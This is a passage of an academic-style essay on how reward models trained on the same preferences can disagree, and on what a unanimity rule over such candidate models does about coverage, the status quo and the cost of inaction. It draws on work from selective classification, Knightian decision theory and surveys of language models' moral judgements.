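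Base models can also differ in their training after pretraining. Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on five versions of the same pretrained Llama model, one untouched and four that developers had trained further in different ways. The reward models' average scores ranged from 64.9 to 72.8. The preference data matter as well. When they switched the Llama-based model from one preference dataset to another, its score for staying on topic rose from 76 to 92, while its factual accuracy score fell from 75 to 63.

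Reward models also tend to favour text from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and for Tulu, a family built on Llama. The tendency remained when they separated the reward models by training data. How much two reward models disagree may therefore depend on which language model wrote the responses.

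The base model's influence extends to the finished chatbot. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained eight chatbots, combining two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. They gave the chatbots situations in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that deserves one star, and inferred from the answers how much weight each chatbot gave to being informative and to being kind. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. A dataset that emphasises truthfulness raised the weight on information for both base models, but the Qwen-based chatbots generally stayed more focused on information than the Llama-based ones. The exception was the balance between information and kindness that the chatbots projected, which ended up similar in all four chatbots trained with one of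 the two methods. That method used the same reward model throughout, so the differences that remained cannot have come from the reward model.

### Separating seed effects from base-model effects

The figures from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the seeds affect scores. When one reward model selects a summary, the gain in score is about 76% as large under models with different pretraining as under the selecting model, and about 89% as large under models with the same pretraining. If scores behave like sums of independent parts, about 76% of the variation in a model's scores is common to all 25 models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 11% from the fine-tuning seed. For assistant replies, the shares are about 81%, 8% and 11%.

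The common part reflects more than human preferences. All 25 models have T5's architecture and were pretrained on the same web text, so any leaning that comes from either also counts as common. The comparison between Llama and Gemma suggests that such leanings exist, but an experiment with a single family of models cannot detect them.

Seed effects are arbitrary, so nobody can tell before training which of two seeds will produce the reward model that favours longer replies, but averaging over many seeds cancels most of the effect. Base-model effects are systematic and recur across sizes and versions. A developer can measure them once and expect to see them again, but training more reward models from the same base model will not average them out. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds in their own experiments, so they did not measure how much the gap varies from run to run. Chance is still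 an unlikely explanation, because the same difference appeared in the public reward models and in the language models they were built on.

Even small sources of randomness can change the scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten final layers on top of one frozen Gemma model, using the same preferences. The ten scores for the same response varied widely. So did the margin between the preferred and the rejected response, so the layers differed by more than a constant added to every score. Different margins do not necessarily mean different rankings, since one layer could produce larger numbers than another. The layers were also trained for only half a pass through the data. When only the last layer can change, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima, so longer training might have made the ten much more alike.

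The training method can have a systematic effect as well. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with those implicit in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The implicit model's score for a response depends on how much more likely training has made that response. The two kinds were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the ordinary reward model did better in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, it did better in 95% of them, by three percentage points on average and seven at most. A developer can use this result to choose the ordinary reward model, but there is no similar general rule for choosing a seed.

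Whether a base-model effect counts as underspecification depends on whether the base model is held fixed. If a company always starts from the same Llama model, its procedure will produce the same leaning every time, so the leaning isn't underspecified. But if a Gemma-based model without that leaning fits the preferences equally well, the preferences alone don't justify the leaning, and an admissible set should include both models.

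No published experiment appears to have trained reward models from several base models, with several seeds for each, and compared them on the same novel outputs, so the relative size of the base-model and seed effects is unknown. A designer who fills an admissible set with ten seeds of one base model will probably miss some of the disagreement. For example, ten Gemma-based candidates might unanimously approve a proposal that trades some personal freedom for closer communities, while a Llama-based candidate trained on the same preferences would veto it.

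## What a unanimity rule does with a set of candidate models

Under a unanimity rule, a system does not act when its candidate models disagree. To judge the rule, a designer has to know how often the system answers and how far to trust those answers. Both are easiest to work out for prediction, where the system returns "don't know" if the models disagree. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) studied this version in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, using a program that translates questions about US geography into database queries. Their motivating example is a person who asks how many painkillers to take, where a wrong answer is worse than none.

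Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of models and $(x_i, y_i)$ the $n$ training questions with their correct answers. The rule keeps every model that reproduces all of those answers:

$$C = \{\, M \in \mathcal{M} : M(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n \,\}$$

It answers a new question $x$ only if every model in $C$ gives the same answer. The proof that such an answer is right takes two lines:

1. The true model reproduces the training answers, so it belongs to $C$.
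2. If all the models in $C$ give the same answer to $x$, the true model gives it too, so it is correct.

No rule with this guarantee can answer more often. If two models in $C$ give different answers to $x$, any answer the system gives contradicts at least one of them. That model could be the true one, because both fit the data.

The proof assumes that the class contains the true model, that the training answers are correct, and that the right answers do not change later. The last assumption could fail for a detector of illegal images if the law changes, as *Beyond Perturbations* mentions. But the proof does not depend on where the new questions come from, so the guarantee, unlike a held-out test, also covers novel cases. Someone who picks difficult questions can make the system answer less often, but cannot make it answer wrongly.

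### Combinations of training questions

In the simplest version of the translation task, Khani and colleagues represent a question as a list of word counts $x$ and a query as a list of predicate counts, where predicates are the terms of the query language. A model is a matrix $M$ that records how many of each predicate a given word contributes, so the predicted query is $xM$. If the training questions are the rows of $S$ and their queries are the rows of $T$, the models in $C$ are the solutions of $SM = T$.

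Suppose the training data contain "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The word counts for "area of Ohio" are then a combination of the training questions:

$$\text{area of Ohio} = \text{area of Iowa} + \text{cities in Ohio} - \text{cities in Iowa}$$

Every model in $C$ gives the correct query for each phrase on the right, so they all give the same query for the new phrase. They may still differ on what "of" contributes by itself.

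Khani and colleagues prove that, if the entries of $M$ can be any real numbers, the rule answers exactly those questions that are combinations of training questions. As in the example, if $x = \alpha^\top S$ for some coefficients $\alpha$, then $xM = \alpha^\top SM = \alpha^\top T$ for every solution $M$. If $x$ is not such a combination, there is a direction $b$ with $Sb = 0$ and $xb \neq 0$. Adding a multiple of $b$ to a column of $M$ leaves every training answer unchanged but can change the answer to $x$ by any amount. For example, the rule does not answer a question about population if the word "population" never occurred in training.

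Extra constraints on the candidate models can only enlarge the set of inputs that the unanimity rule answers. For example, if no word can contribute a negative number of predicates, and the query for "cities in Iowa" does not mention Ohio, then none of those three words contributes the predicate for Ohio. Without that constraint, the training equations would allow one word to contribute the predicate and another to cancel it.

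For these linear models, checking unanimity requires comparing only two members of $C$, provided the second is drawn at random from around the first. If any models in $C$ disagree about a question, the chance that these two give exactly the same answer is zero. This shortcut doesn't work for yes-or-no classifiers, where two models can easily agree by chance while others in the set disagree.

### GeoQuery and the effect of noise

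Khani and colleagues tested the rule on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. All of its answers were correct. It recovered the predicates for 70% of the test questions, and in 84% of those cases the predicates fit together into a complete query in only one way, so it fully translated 59% of the questions. The best ordinary system of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, though it used more hand-designed features. On the 280 test questions, that system would get about 255 right and 25 wrong, while the unanimity rule got about 165 right and none wrong, and left about 115 unanswered.

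The proof did not strictly apply because real questions do not quite fit the linear model, so the perfect score is encouraging. But 165 correct answers in a row would not be surprising even if the true error rate were between 1% and 2%.

The guarantee can still hold when the training data contain errors, if the designer can put an upper bound on their number. The rule then keeps every model that contradicts at most, say, ten training entries, rather than only those that fit perfectly. If there are no more than ten errors, the true model is still in the set. But the set also contains many more wrong models, which can only add disagreement. In experiments with artificial data, permitting more errors shrank the answered region but left precision at 100%.

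Allowing real-valued models any error reduces coverage to zero, because every entry of the matrix can then vary slightly and no two models need give exactly the same output for any input. For GeoQuery, the researchers therefore discarded training questions that did not fit instead of permitting errors. Reward models also return real numbers, and none predicts all of its annotators' choices. A rule that required identical scores from every model in their Rashomon set would never act, so a workable rule must require only that the models agree on the choice.

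### Coverage in learning theory

Learning theorists call $C$ the version space, a term from Mitchell (1977). It is a Rashomon set with zero tolerance around a reference model that makes no errors on the training data.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstains on no more than a small, chosen share of cases from the training distribution. They prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements for very complicated concepts, but only with a teacher who breaks the concept into simple parts and teaches them one at a time. For the tax rules on who counts as a dependant, one lesson might cover "my child or my parent"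 and another "under 19 or in college". Each part has few enough possible definitions for the algorithm to list all those that fit the examples, and the program abstains when the listed definitions disagree. Without such help, the requirements can be very hard to meet. Even for rectangles and evenly spread data, meeting them takes exponentially many examples, according to a 1990 result by Kivinen cited in *Beyond Perturbations*.

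How much coverage ordinary training data can guarantee is the subject of El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. For a class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ models and $m$ training cases, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule's coverage of familiar cases is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal{F}|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

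With 1,000 models, 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule answers at least 93% of familiar cases. The corresponding bound for a system that always answers depends on the logarithm of $|\mathcal{F}|$ instead of $|\mathcal{F}|$ itself, and limits its error rate to about 0.1%. In the worst case, eliminating that 0.1% could mean leaving 7% of cases unanswered. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A neural network's weights have so many possible settings that the bound does not guarantee the rule will answer any cases.

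For infinite classes of models, coverage can be zero even on familiar cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example with a deliberately bad distribution, in which cases are spread along two arcs that bulge towards each other, with "yes" on one arc and "no" on the other. Any straight line that separates the training cases is a possible model. For any new point on an arc, however many training cases there are, one of these lines separates the point from its neighbours. The models therefore disagree about every new point, and the rule never gives an answer. If the cases instead come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, the guaranteed coverage for linear classifiers approaches 100% as the data grow.

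A quantity called the star number determines which classes are safe from such examples. Suppose one model in the class differs from each of $s$ others on exactly one case in some collection of $s$ cases, a different case each time. The star number is the largest $s$ for which this is possible. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) cites a theorem that, if this number is finite, the number of abstentions grows at most logarithmically with the number of cases. If it is infinite, the rule keeps abstaining on a substantial share of cases under some distributions. The star number is 2 for rules of the form "yes above some age" and infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features.

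Stronger assumptions can restore coverage. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, considers only classifiers whose relative scores for the labels change gradually between images that a trained network represents as similar. Given labels for 50 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, these classifiers all agreed on up to 80% of the images when an algorithm chose the 50 so that their neighbourhoods covered as much of the collection as possible. Coverage was 51% for a random choice and 14% for a method that picks images as far apart as possible. Khosravani points out that agreement within this class implies correctness only under further assumptions.

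El-Yaniv and Wiener's first paper assumes a perfect model and perfect data. Their later paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drops both assumptions. Under a technical condition, a system can match the best model in the class on every case it answers, and it declines a smaller share of cases as the data grow. This result is more relevant to reward models because annotators' choices are noisy, but the guarantee is weaker because the best model in the class may itself be wrong. The method also requires finding the model with the lowest error on noisy data, which can be computationally infeasible.

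### Coverage when the cases change

A change of distribution does not affect whether unanimous answers are correct, but it can make them much rarer. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that the region where the version space agrees is the largest on which any learner can guarantee correct answers. For several well-behaved families of distributions, they also calculate how much of a new distribution falls inside that region. Nobody can give such a figure for arbitrary new cases, since all of them might fall outside the region.

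*Beyond Perturbations* therefore limits abstention on the training distribution and errors on the new one. A bound on abstention for the new cases follows:

$$\text{abstention}_{\text{new}} \le \text{abstention}_{\text{train}} + \text{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. If 90% of new cases are familiar and 10% lie in a blind spot, TV is 0.1, so the abstention rate rises by at most ten percentage points. If the two distributions do not overlap, TV is 1 and the system may abstain on everything.

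Achieving this for flexible classes requires giving up strict unanimity. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval on a line and "no" elsewhere, and every training case is a "no". A tiny interval could lie in any gap between training cases, so a strict rule abstains on every new case. *Beyond Perturbations* describes a softer rule for a system that can examine the new cases before answering them. It abstains only in gaps that contain more than $k$ new cases and answers "no" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the rule makes at most $k$ errors. The general algorithm similarly looks for models that match the chosen one in training but contradict it on many new cases, and abstains where they conflict. It still answers when a conflict affects only a few new cases.

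### From predictions to choices

A system that acts cannot return "don't know", because doing nothing also has consequences. The economist Truman Bewley addressed this problem in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). The usual theory of choice under uncertainty assumes that a person can rank any two options. Bewley drops that assumption and adds one called inertia, under which a person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

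In Bewley's theory a person has a utility function $u$ and a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions that all seem possible. The person exchanges the status quo $g$ for an alternative $f$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) suggests, as an application, a doctor's choice between an established treatment and a new one. If the established treatment cures 60% of patients, the doctor keeps it when the new one might cure anywhere from 55% to 90%, but switches when the range is 65% to 90%.

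The candidates in this theory are beliefs about the world, whereas value models differ about what is good, but the mathematics is similar. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) studies incomplete preferences that come from a set of utility functions, and notes that one decision maker may be several agents with different utilities. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes groups whose members may differ in both beliefs and utilities. An AI system could face both kinds of disagreement, and then any plausible combination of a forecast and a value model can block a choice.

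As with predictions, no other rule can act more often and still be sure never to replace the status quo with something worse. But unlike answering "don't know", which is never wrong, keeping the status quo can be a mistake, because it may be much worse than the alternative.

The condition also leaves open what to do when several alternatives beat the status quo but the candidates disagree about which is best. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, extends Bewley's approach to this case. The decision maker first discards every option that fails the unanimous comparison with the status quo, then ranks the rest by combining their expected utilities under the different beliefs. Combining value models this way requires putting their scores on a common scale, which the unanimity rule does not require.

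### The two-feature example

The earlier value model $v_w = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$, with reported satisfaction $x_1$ and actual welfare $x_2$, shows what the rule accepts. Let the status quo be $(5, 5)$, which scores 5 at every weight. A proposal that changes the features by $d_1$ and $d_2$ changes the score by

$$w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2$$

If the weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest value of this expression is the smaller of $d_1$ and $d_2$. The rule therefore accepts a proposal only if both features rise. The table also shows two wider ranges: the Rashomon set from the earlier calculation (−0.5 to 1.5) and all real numbers.

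| Proposal | Gain at $w=0$ | Gain at $w=1$ | Weights from 0 to 1 in favour | Range 0 to 1 | Range −0.5 to 1.5 | Any real weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 1 | 1 | 100% | accept | accept | accept |
| (10, 6) | 1 | 5 | 100% | accept | block | block |
| (9, 4) | −1 | 4 | 80% | block | block | block |
| (100, 4) | −1 | 95 | 99% | block | block | block |

The proposal (100, 4) improves the score at every weight above 1/96, which is about 99% of the weights from 0 to 1, but the remaining 1% are enough to block it under a unanimity rule. If the weight can be any real number, only proposals with $x_1 = x_2$ can pass, because any difference between the features produces a loss at some extreme weight. This matches the linear result for prediction, where data in which the two features are always equal determine only the value of raising both together.

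For a Rashomon set centred on the best-fitting weight $w^*$, the rule accepts a proposal if

$$w^* d_1 + (1-w^*)\,d_2 > \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\sigma}\,|d_1 - d_2|$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $\sigma$ the typical gap between the features in training. The left side is the gain according to the best-fitting model, and the right side is half the spread among the candidates. With the earlier values ($\epsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$), the factor in front of the gap is 1. A familiar proposal with a gap of 0.1 passes if the best-fitting model gives it a gain of more than 0.1, but a novel one with a gap of 10 needs a gain of more than 10. The rule does not stall on every novel case, but it requires a much larger improvement there.

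Small changes to the set can reverse a decision. With $w^* = 0.5$, a tolerance of 0.0025 admits weights from 0 to 1, and the unanimity rule blocks (100, 4). A tolerance of 0.0023 admits weights from about 0.02 to 0.98, which all favour (100, 4), so the rule allows it. A designer could not determine which tolerance is right from experiments on familiar cases.

Decisions also depend on how proposals are bundled. The rule blocks changes of $(+4, -1)$ and $(-1, +4)$ when they are proposed separately, but accepts them as a bundle because together they add 3 to each feature.

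### High coverage with selective ensembles

Coverage looks much better in experiments with ordinary classifiers. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine, and grouped networks trained with different seeds. A selective ensemble gives the group's most common prediction if its lead is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. At the 5% level, 9 votes out of 10 or 15 out of 20 are enough. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, because even a 5 to 0 vote has a 6.25% probability when both answers are equally likely.

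With 20 networks, the abstention rate was between about 1.5% and 4% on six of the seven datasets and 16.5% on the other, a set of German credit records with only 800 cases. The researchers compared many pairs of ensembles and never found two that gave conflicting answers to the same test case.

Strict unanimity would have left more cases undecided. At least two of the individual networks disagreed on 57% of the German credit cases and on 4% to 10% of the cases in the other datasets. Even so, coverage of 90% or more is far from the standstill in the two-feature example. The test cases resembled the training data, and the networks in each group came from one training procedure, which probably reaches only a small part of the Rashomon set. In the two-feature example, any weight within the tolerance can block a decision, even the most extreme.

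The two methods also guarantee different things. On any case, a selective ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning an answer other than the one the training procedure produces most often across seeds. Black and colleagues point out that the most common answer can be wrong. On a dataset of doses for the blood thinner warfarin, ensembles of 20 models answered 97% of the cases and were right on about 69% of those.

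### The cost of doing nothing

Abstaining does little harm if a capable person takes over. Khani and colleagues suggest handing over to a person in critical applications, with the unanimous system as a first filter. Without such a person, someone who asks about painkillers and gets no answer may stay in pain or guess the dose.

One way to account for this is to give each abstention a fixed penalty, as Kalai and Kanade do in a model that goes back to Chow. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for an abstention, the system should answer whenever its chance of error is below 10%. A unanimity rule treats abstention as having no penalty, since any possible error is enough to prevent an answer.

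Vetoing (100, 4) could forgo a large gain. If all weights from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the proposal would have an expected gain of 47 and a maximum loss of 1. But the share of weights that favor the proposal is not the probability that it is an improvement. Someone who thinks that reported satisfaction has no value in itself would put most of the probability near $w = 0$, where the proposal only reduces welfare, and would welcome the veto. Under the unanimity rule, the designer doesn't have to choose these probabilities, but without them a far-fetched objection counts as much as a serious one.

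Falling back on the status quo isn't neutral either, because it favors whichever option came first. The rule blocks a move from (5, 5) to (9, 4) and also the move back. Ortoleva cites evidence that people similarly favor the status quo with pension plans and car insurance, and describes an experiment in which participants tended to keep a gamble with unknown odds rather than exchange it for one with known odds. In Ortoleva's model of a financial market, investors who start with a safe asset demand extra return to give it up, even if they are indifferent to risk.

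Doing nothing may also allow things to get worse. Suppose a situation will decline from (5, 5) to (3, 3) without intervention, and the best available plan leads to (4.5, 4.5). A system that compares the plan with present conditions rejects it, while one that compares it with the result of inaction accepts it. The second comparison is the right one, but it requires a forecast, and the candidates may disagree about the forecast too.

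A system can abstain more often for some people than for others. *Beyond Perturbations* discusses commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces. The paper advises against using its abstaining method there, since uneven refusals can also do harm, and recommends collecting more diverse data. A unanimity rule over value models could likewise abstain more often for people whose circumstances are rare in the preference data, because the candidates would disagree more often about their requests. Those people would then be left with the status quo more often than others.

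## Whether the disputed cases are the important ones, and what else could cause the dispute

How much harm a unanimity rule does depends on which cases it leaves undecided. A system that did nothing in 5% of cases would do little harm if they were all disputes about the wording of emails, but a great deal if they included every decision about a new vaccine.

There are two reasons to fear something like the vaccine case. High-stakes choices are often unprecedented, so the training distribution contains few cases like them. A powerful optimiser also searches for options that score far higher than ordinary ones, which takes it beyond familiar cases even when the problem is old. If candidate value models disagree on novel cases, the rule would stall where the most is at stake.

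### Extreme options

Alexander (2018) points out in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, that correlated measures often have different top scorers. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness show a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

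Children could learn the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a happy millionaire and an unhappy prisoner, without learning whether it means satisfaction with life or positive emotion. Two children who learned different rules could agree in almost every conversation but disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. Alexander describes them as classifiers trained on ambiguous data, which is the underspecification explanation applied to people. The essay then extends the argument to morality. Utilitarian and religious ethics both favour charity and condemn theft, but at the extreme, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with drugged rats, and religious ethics might recommend an eternity of hymns.

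Alexander doubts that the strength example fits morality. Someone with a great grip still has fairly strong arms, but a universe of drugged rats is abominable from a religious point of view, not second best. He instead compares morality to a railway map on which several lines share a track through the centre and then branch off to opposite ends of the region.

A unanimity rule would behave very differently in these two situations. Suppose the scores of two candidates are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and one candidate scores an option 3 standard deviations above average. The other candidate's score for it will average 2.7, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. If the status quo is an average option, the chance that the second candidate vetoes the change is less than one in a billion. If both candidates score the status quo at 2.5, the chance is about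 a third. So when scores are highly but imperfectly correlated, the candidates disagree about which excellent option is best, and vetoes are common only if the status quo is already excellent. Candidates would veto large changes from an ordinary starting point only if their scores branched like the railway lines.

High stakes alone do not make the candidates disagree. In the earlier example of reported satisfaction and actual welfare, multiplying every change in a proposal by ten also multiplies each candidate's gain or loss by ten, so no candidate changes sides. The rule accepts a move from (5, 5) to (6, 6), and it would also accept a move from (5, 5) to (15, 15).

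Optimisation can make the candidates diverge, though, if one feature is cheaper to raise than the other. Suppose a system has a budget of 100, and a point of reported satisfaction costs 1 while a point of welfare costs 10. If it maximises the equally weighted score, it will spend everything on satisfaction. This plan produces no gain under the candidate that counts only welfare, so the rule blocks it. But the same budget could raise both features by about 9 points, which is a gain under every weight from 0 to 1. A system that looks for such plans from the start would stall less often than one that optimises a single score and checks for unanimity afterwards.

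### Grave choices that are familiar, and disputes about trifles

High stakes and novelty also often don't occur together. Drivers decide every day whether to stop for a pedestrian, and the wrong choice can kill someone, but nobody disputes the right one. Some novel options, such as releasing a newly designed plague, would be rejected by every plausible candidate, and the rule correctly keeps the status quo. Novelty leads to a worse outcome only when acting would have been better than keeping the status quo.

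Many disputes are also about minor things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

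| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements would not matter much to anyone outside the conversation, but the annotators sometimes felt strongly about them. Among the diverging pairs in the test data, 74 of 178 in MultiPref and 69 of 147 in HelpSteer2 had annotators with significant preferences on both sides.

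Under a unanimity rule, a dispute about length or format often doesn't need to be resolved. If every candidate ranks both responses above giving no answer, the system can give either one.

### Unanimity on questions with known answers

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often four language models from different developers gave the same answer to questions of varying difficulty. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' work.

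| Benchmark | Problems | Most common answer correct | All four agree | Correct when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
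| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On the mathematics benchmarks, coverage falls steadily as the problems get harder, while unanimous answers remain very reliable. However, the perfect scores on the two AIME competitions come from only 16 unanimous answers, so they are consistent with a true error rate as high as 17%.

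These results show the effect of difficulty rather than stakes, since a wrong answer to an olympiad problem harms nobody. Better models also reduce this kind of disagreement. When Liu used a panel with stronger members, the most common answer was correct on 90% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 70%. But more capable value models might not agree more, because their disagreement may come from a lack of information about what people want rather than a lack of skill.

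Value models, too, will probably be unanimous less often on questions that are hard for each of them. But their unanimity would be weaker evidence of correctness than it is in mathematics. Models that make different mistakes on a mathematics problem will rarely give the same wrong answer, because many wrong answers are possible. A choice between acting and not acting has only one wrong answer, so four models that guessed at random would all agree one time in eight. Values also have no answer key, so nobody could fill in the last column of the table.

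### Language models on moral dilemmas

The closest evidence on values comes from surveys of language models' answers to moral questions. These models are not reward models, but developers trained most of them on human preferences.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, an early survey, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 ambiguous ones. They asked each question in six forms because the wording and the order of the options can affect the answer. Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios, including the one about the pedestrian. Some of the exceptions concerned fairly minor matters. At least seven models strongly favoured faking a foul in basketball, and at least seven favoured taking a shortcut in a marathon.

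Most models had no firm preference in the ambiguous scenarios, but GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 did, and these four largely agreed with one another. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.75, while none had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, made up mostly of open-source models. For example, all four refused to help a terminally ill mother end her life, so candidates can agree even on a grave and contested question. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement. Whether a unanimity rule would have acted on such questions depends on which of the 28 models the designer had included.

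*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) repeated the exercise with five newer models and 100 scenarios. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. They agreed, for example, that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The 21 disputed scenarios included torturing a suspect to find a bomb, editing the genes of human embryos and using autonomous weapons. The pessimistic argument implies that models will split on high-stakes cases like these, but the models also disagreed about harmless taboos.

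The result supports the argument only weakly. Half of the scenarios were variations on just 20 basic cases. The models may also have agreed on the famous dilemmas because they had memorised the textbook answer, as Madur points out. When the models reasoned before answering, the average number of pairs of models that agreed in the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, though the sample is too small to be sure of the increase. But four previously unanimous scenarios became disputed.

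The largest study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), was designed to provoke disagreement. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Some versions of a request leaned towards one value, which made it harder to satisfy both. Twelve models from four companies responded to the requests. One of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, described possible responses to each request on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used this scale to score the actual responses.

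At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of 300,000 varied requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. These shares are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, since the researchers had designed the requests to cause conflict. Many of the conflicts were also about small things, such as whether to simply give a student the code for a homework assignment.

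None of these surveys measured stakes and novelty separately. A direct test would have people rate each scenario on both, then compare disagreement on grave and minor scenarios that are equally familiar. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a link between disagreement and difficult or contested questions, but not the stronger claim that a unanimity rule fails mainly where decisions matter most.

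### Other explanations for the disagreement

The surveys also can't show that underspecification caused the splits. Models from different companies differ in their data, instructions and training methods as well as their seeds. Each rival explanation calls for a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format and chance | Ask each model the same question many times, in several equivalent forms | A model contradicts itself about as often as it contradicts the others |
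| Different training data | Train several seeds on each of two datasets, then test every model on both | The models split by dataset, and each fits the other dataset worse |
| Annotators who truly disagree | Collect many judgements of each pair and train separate models on groups of people with different views | The models split where the groups do, even on familiar pairs |
| Vague instructions | Rewrite an unclear passage and retrain with everything else unchanged | Disagreement falls in the cases that the passage covers, but not elsewhere |
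| No settled answer | Give people more information and time to discuss the disputed cases | People remain divided |

A survey with only yes-or-no questions could report moral disagreement between models that merely favour different words. A model that approves of an action should say "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it is opposed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 dilemmas and found that many did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, tended strongly to answer "no" to both questions. Its bias was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, with 0.70 coming from the word "no" itself and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. When the models rated each course of action on numerical scales, their answers were much more stable, and they broadly agreed on how the dilemmas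 ranked.

Chance also contributes to disagreement among models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) asked models about everyday conflicts from Reddit and found that they changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24% of the verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models agreed with one another on 91% of moral judgements on average. The two papers used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the remaining 9% could be largely this kind of noise.

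Value models may also disagree because they were trained on different data. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tend to weigh moral considerations similarly. We would expect this if fine-tuning caused the differences, but the study could not establish the cause. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models more often stressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often stressed efficiency. They list pretraining data, alignment data and written instructions as possible sources of the differences.

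If a model trained on one company's preferences predicts the other company's preferences badly, the combined data would rule it out, and the dispute would not be a case of underspecification. But different data cannot fully explain why reward models disagree, since they also disagree when trained on identical preferences.

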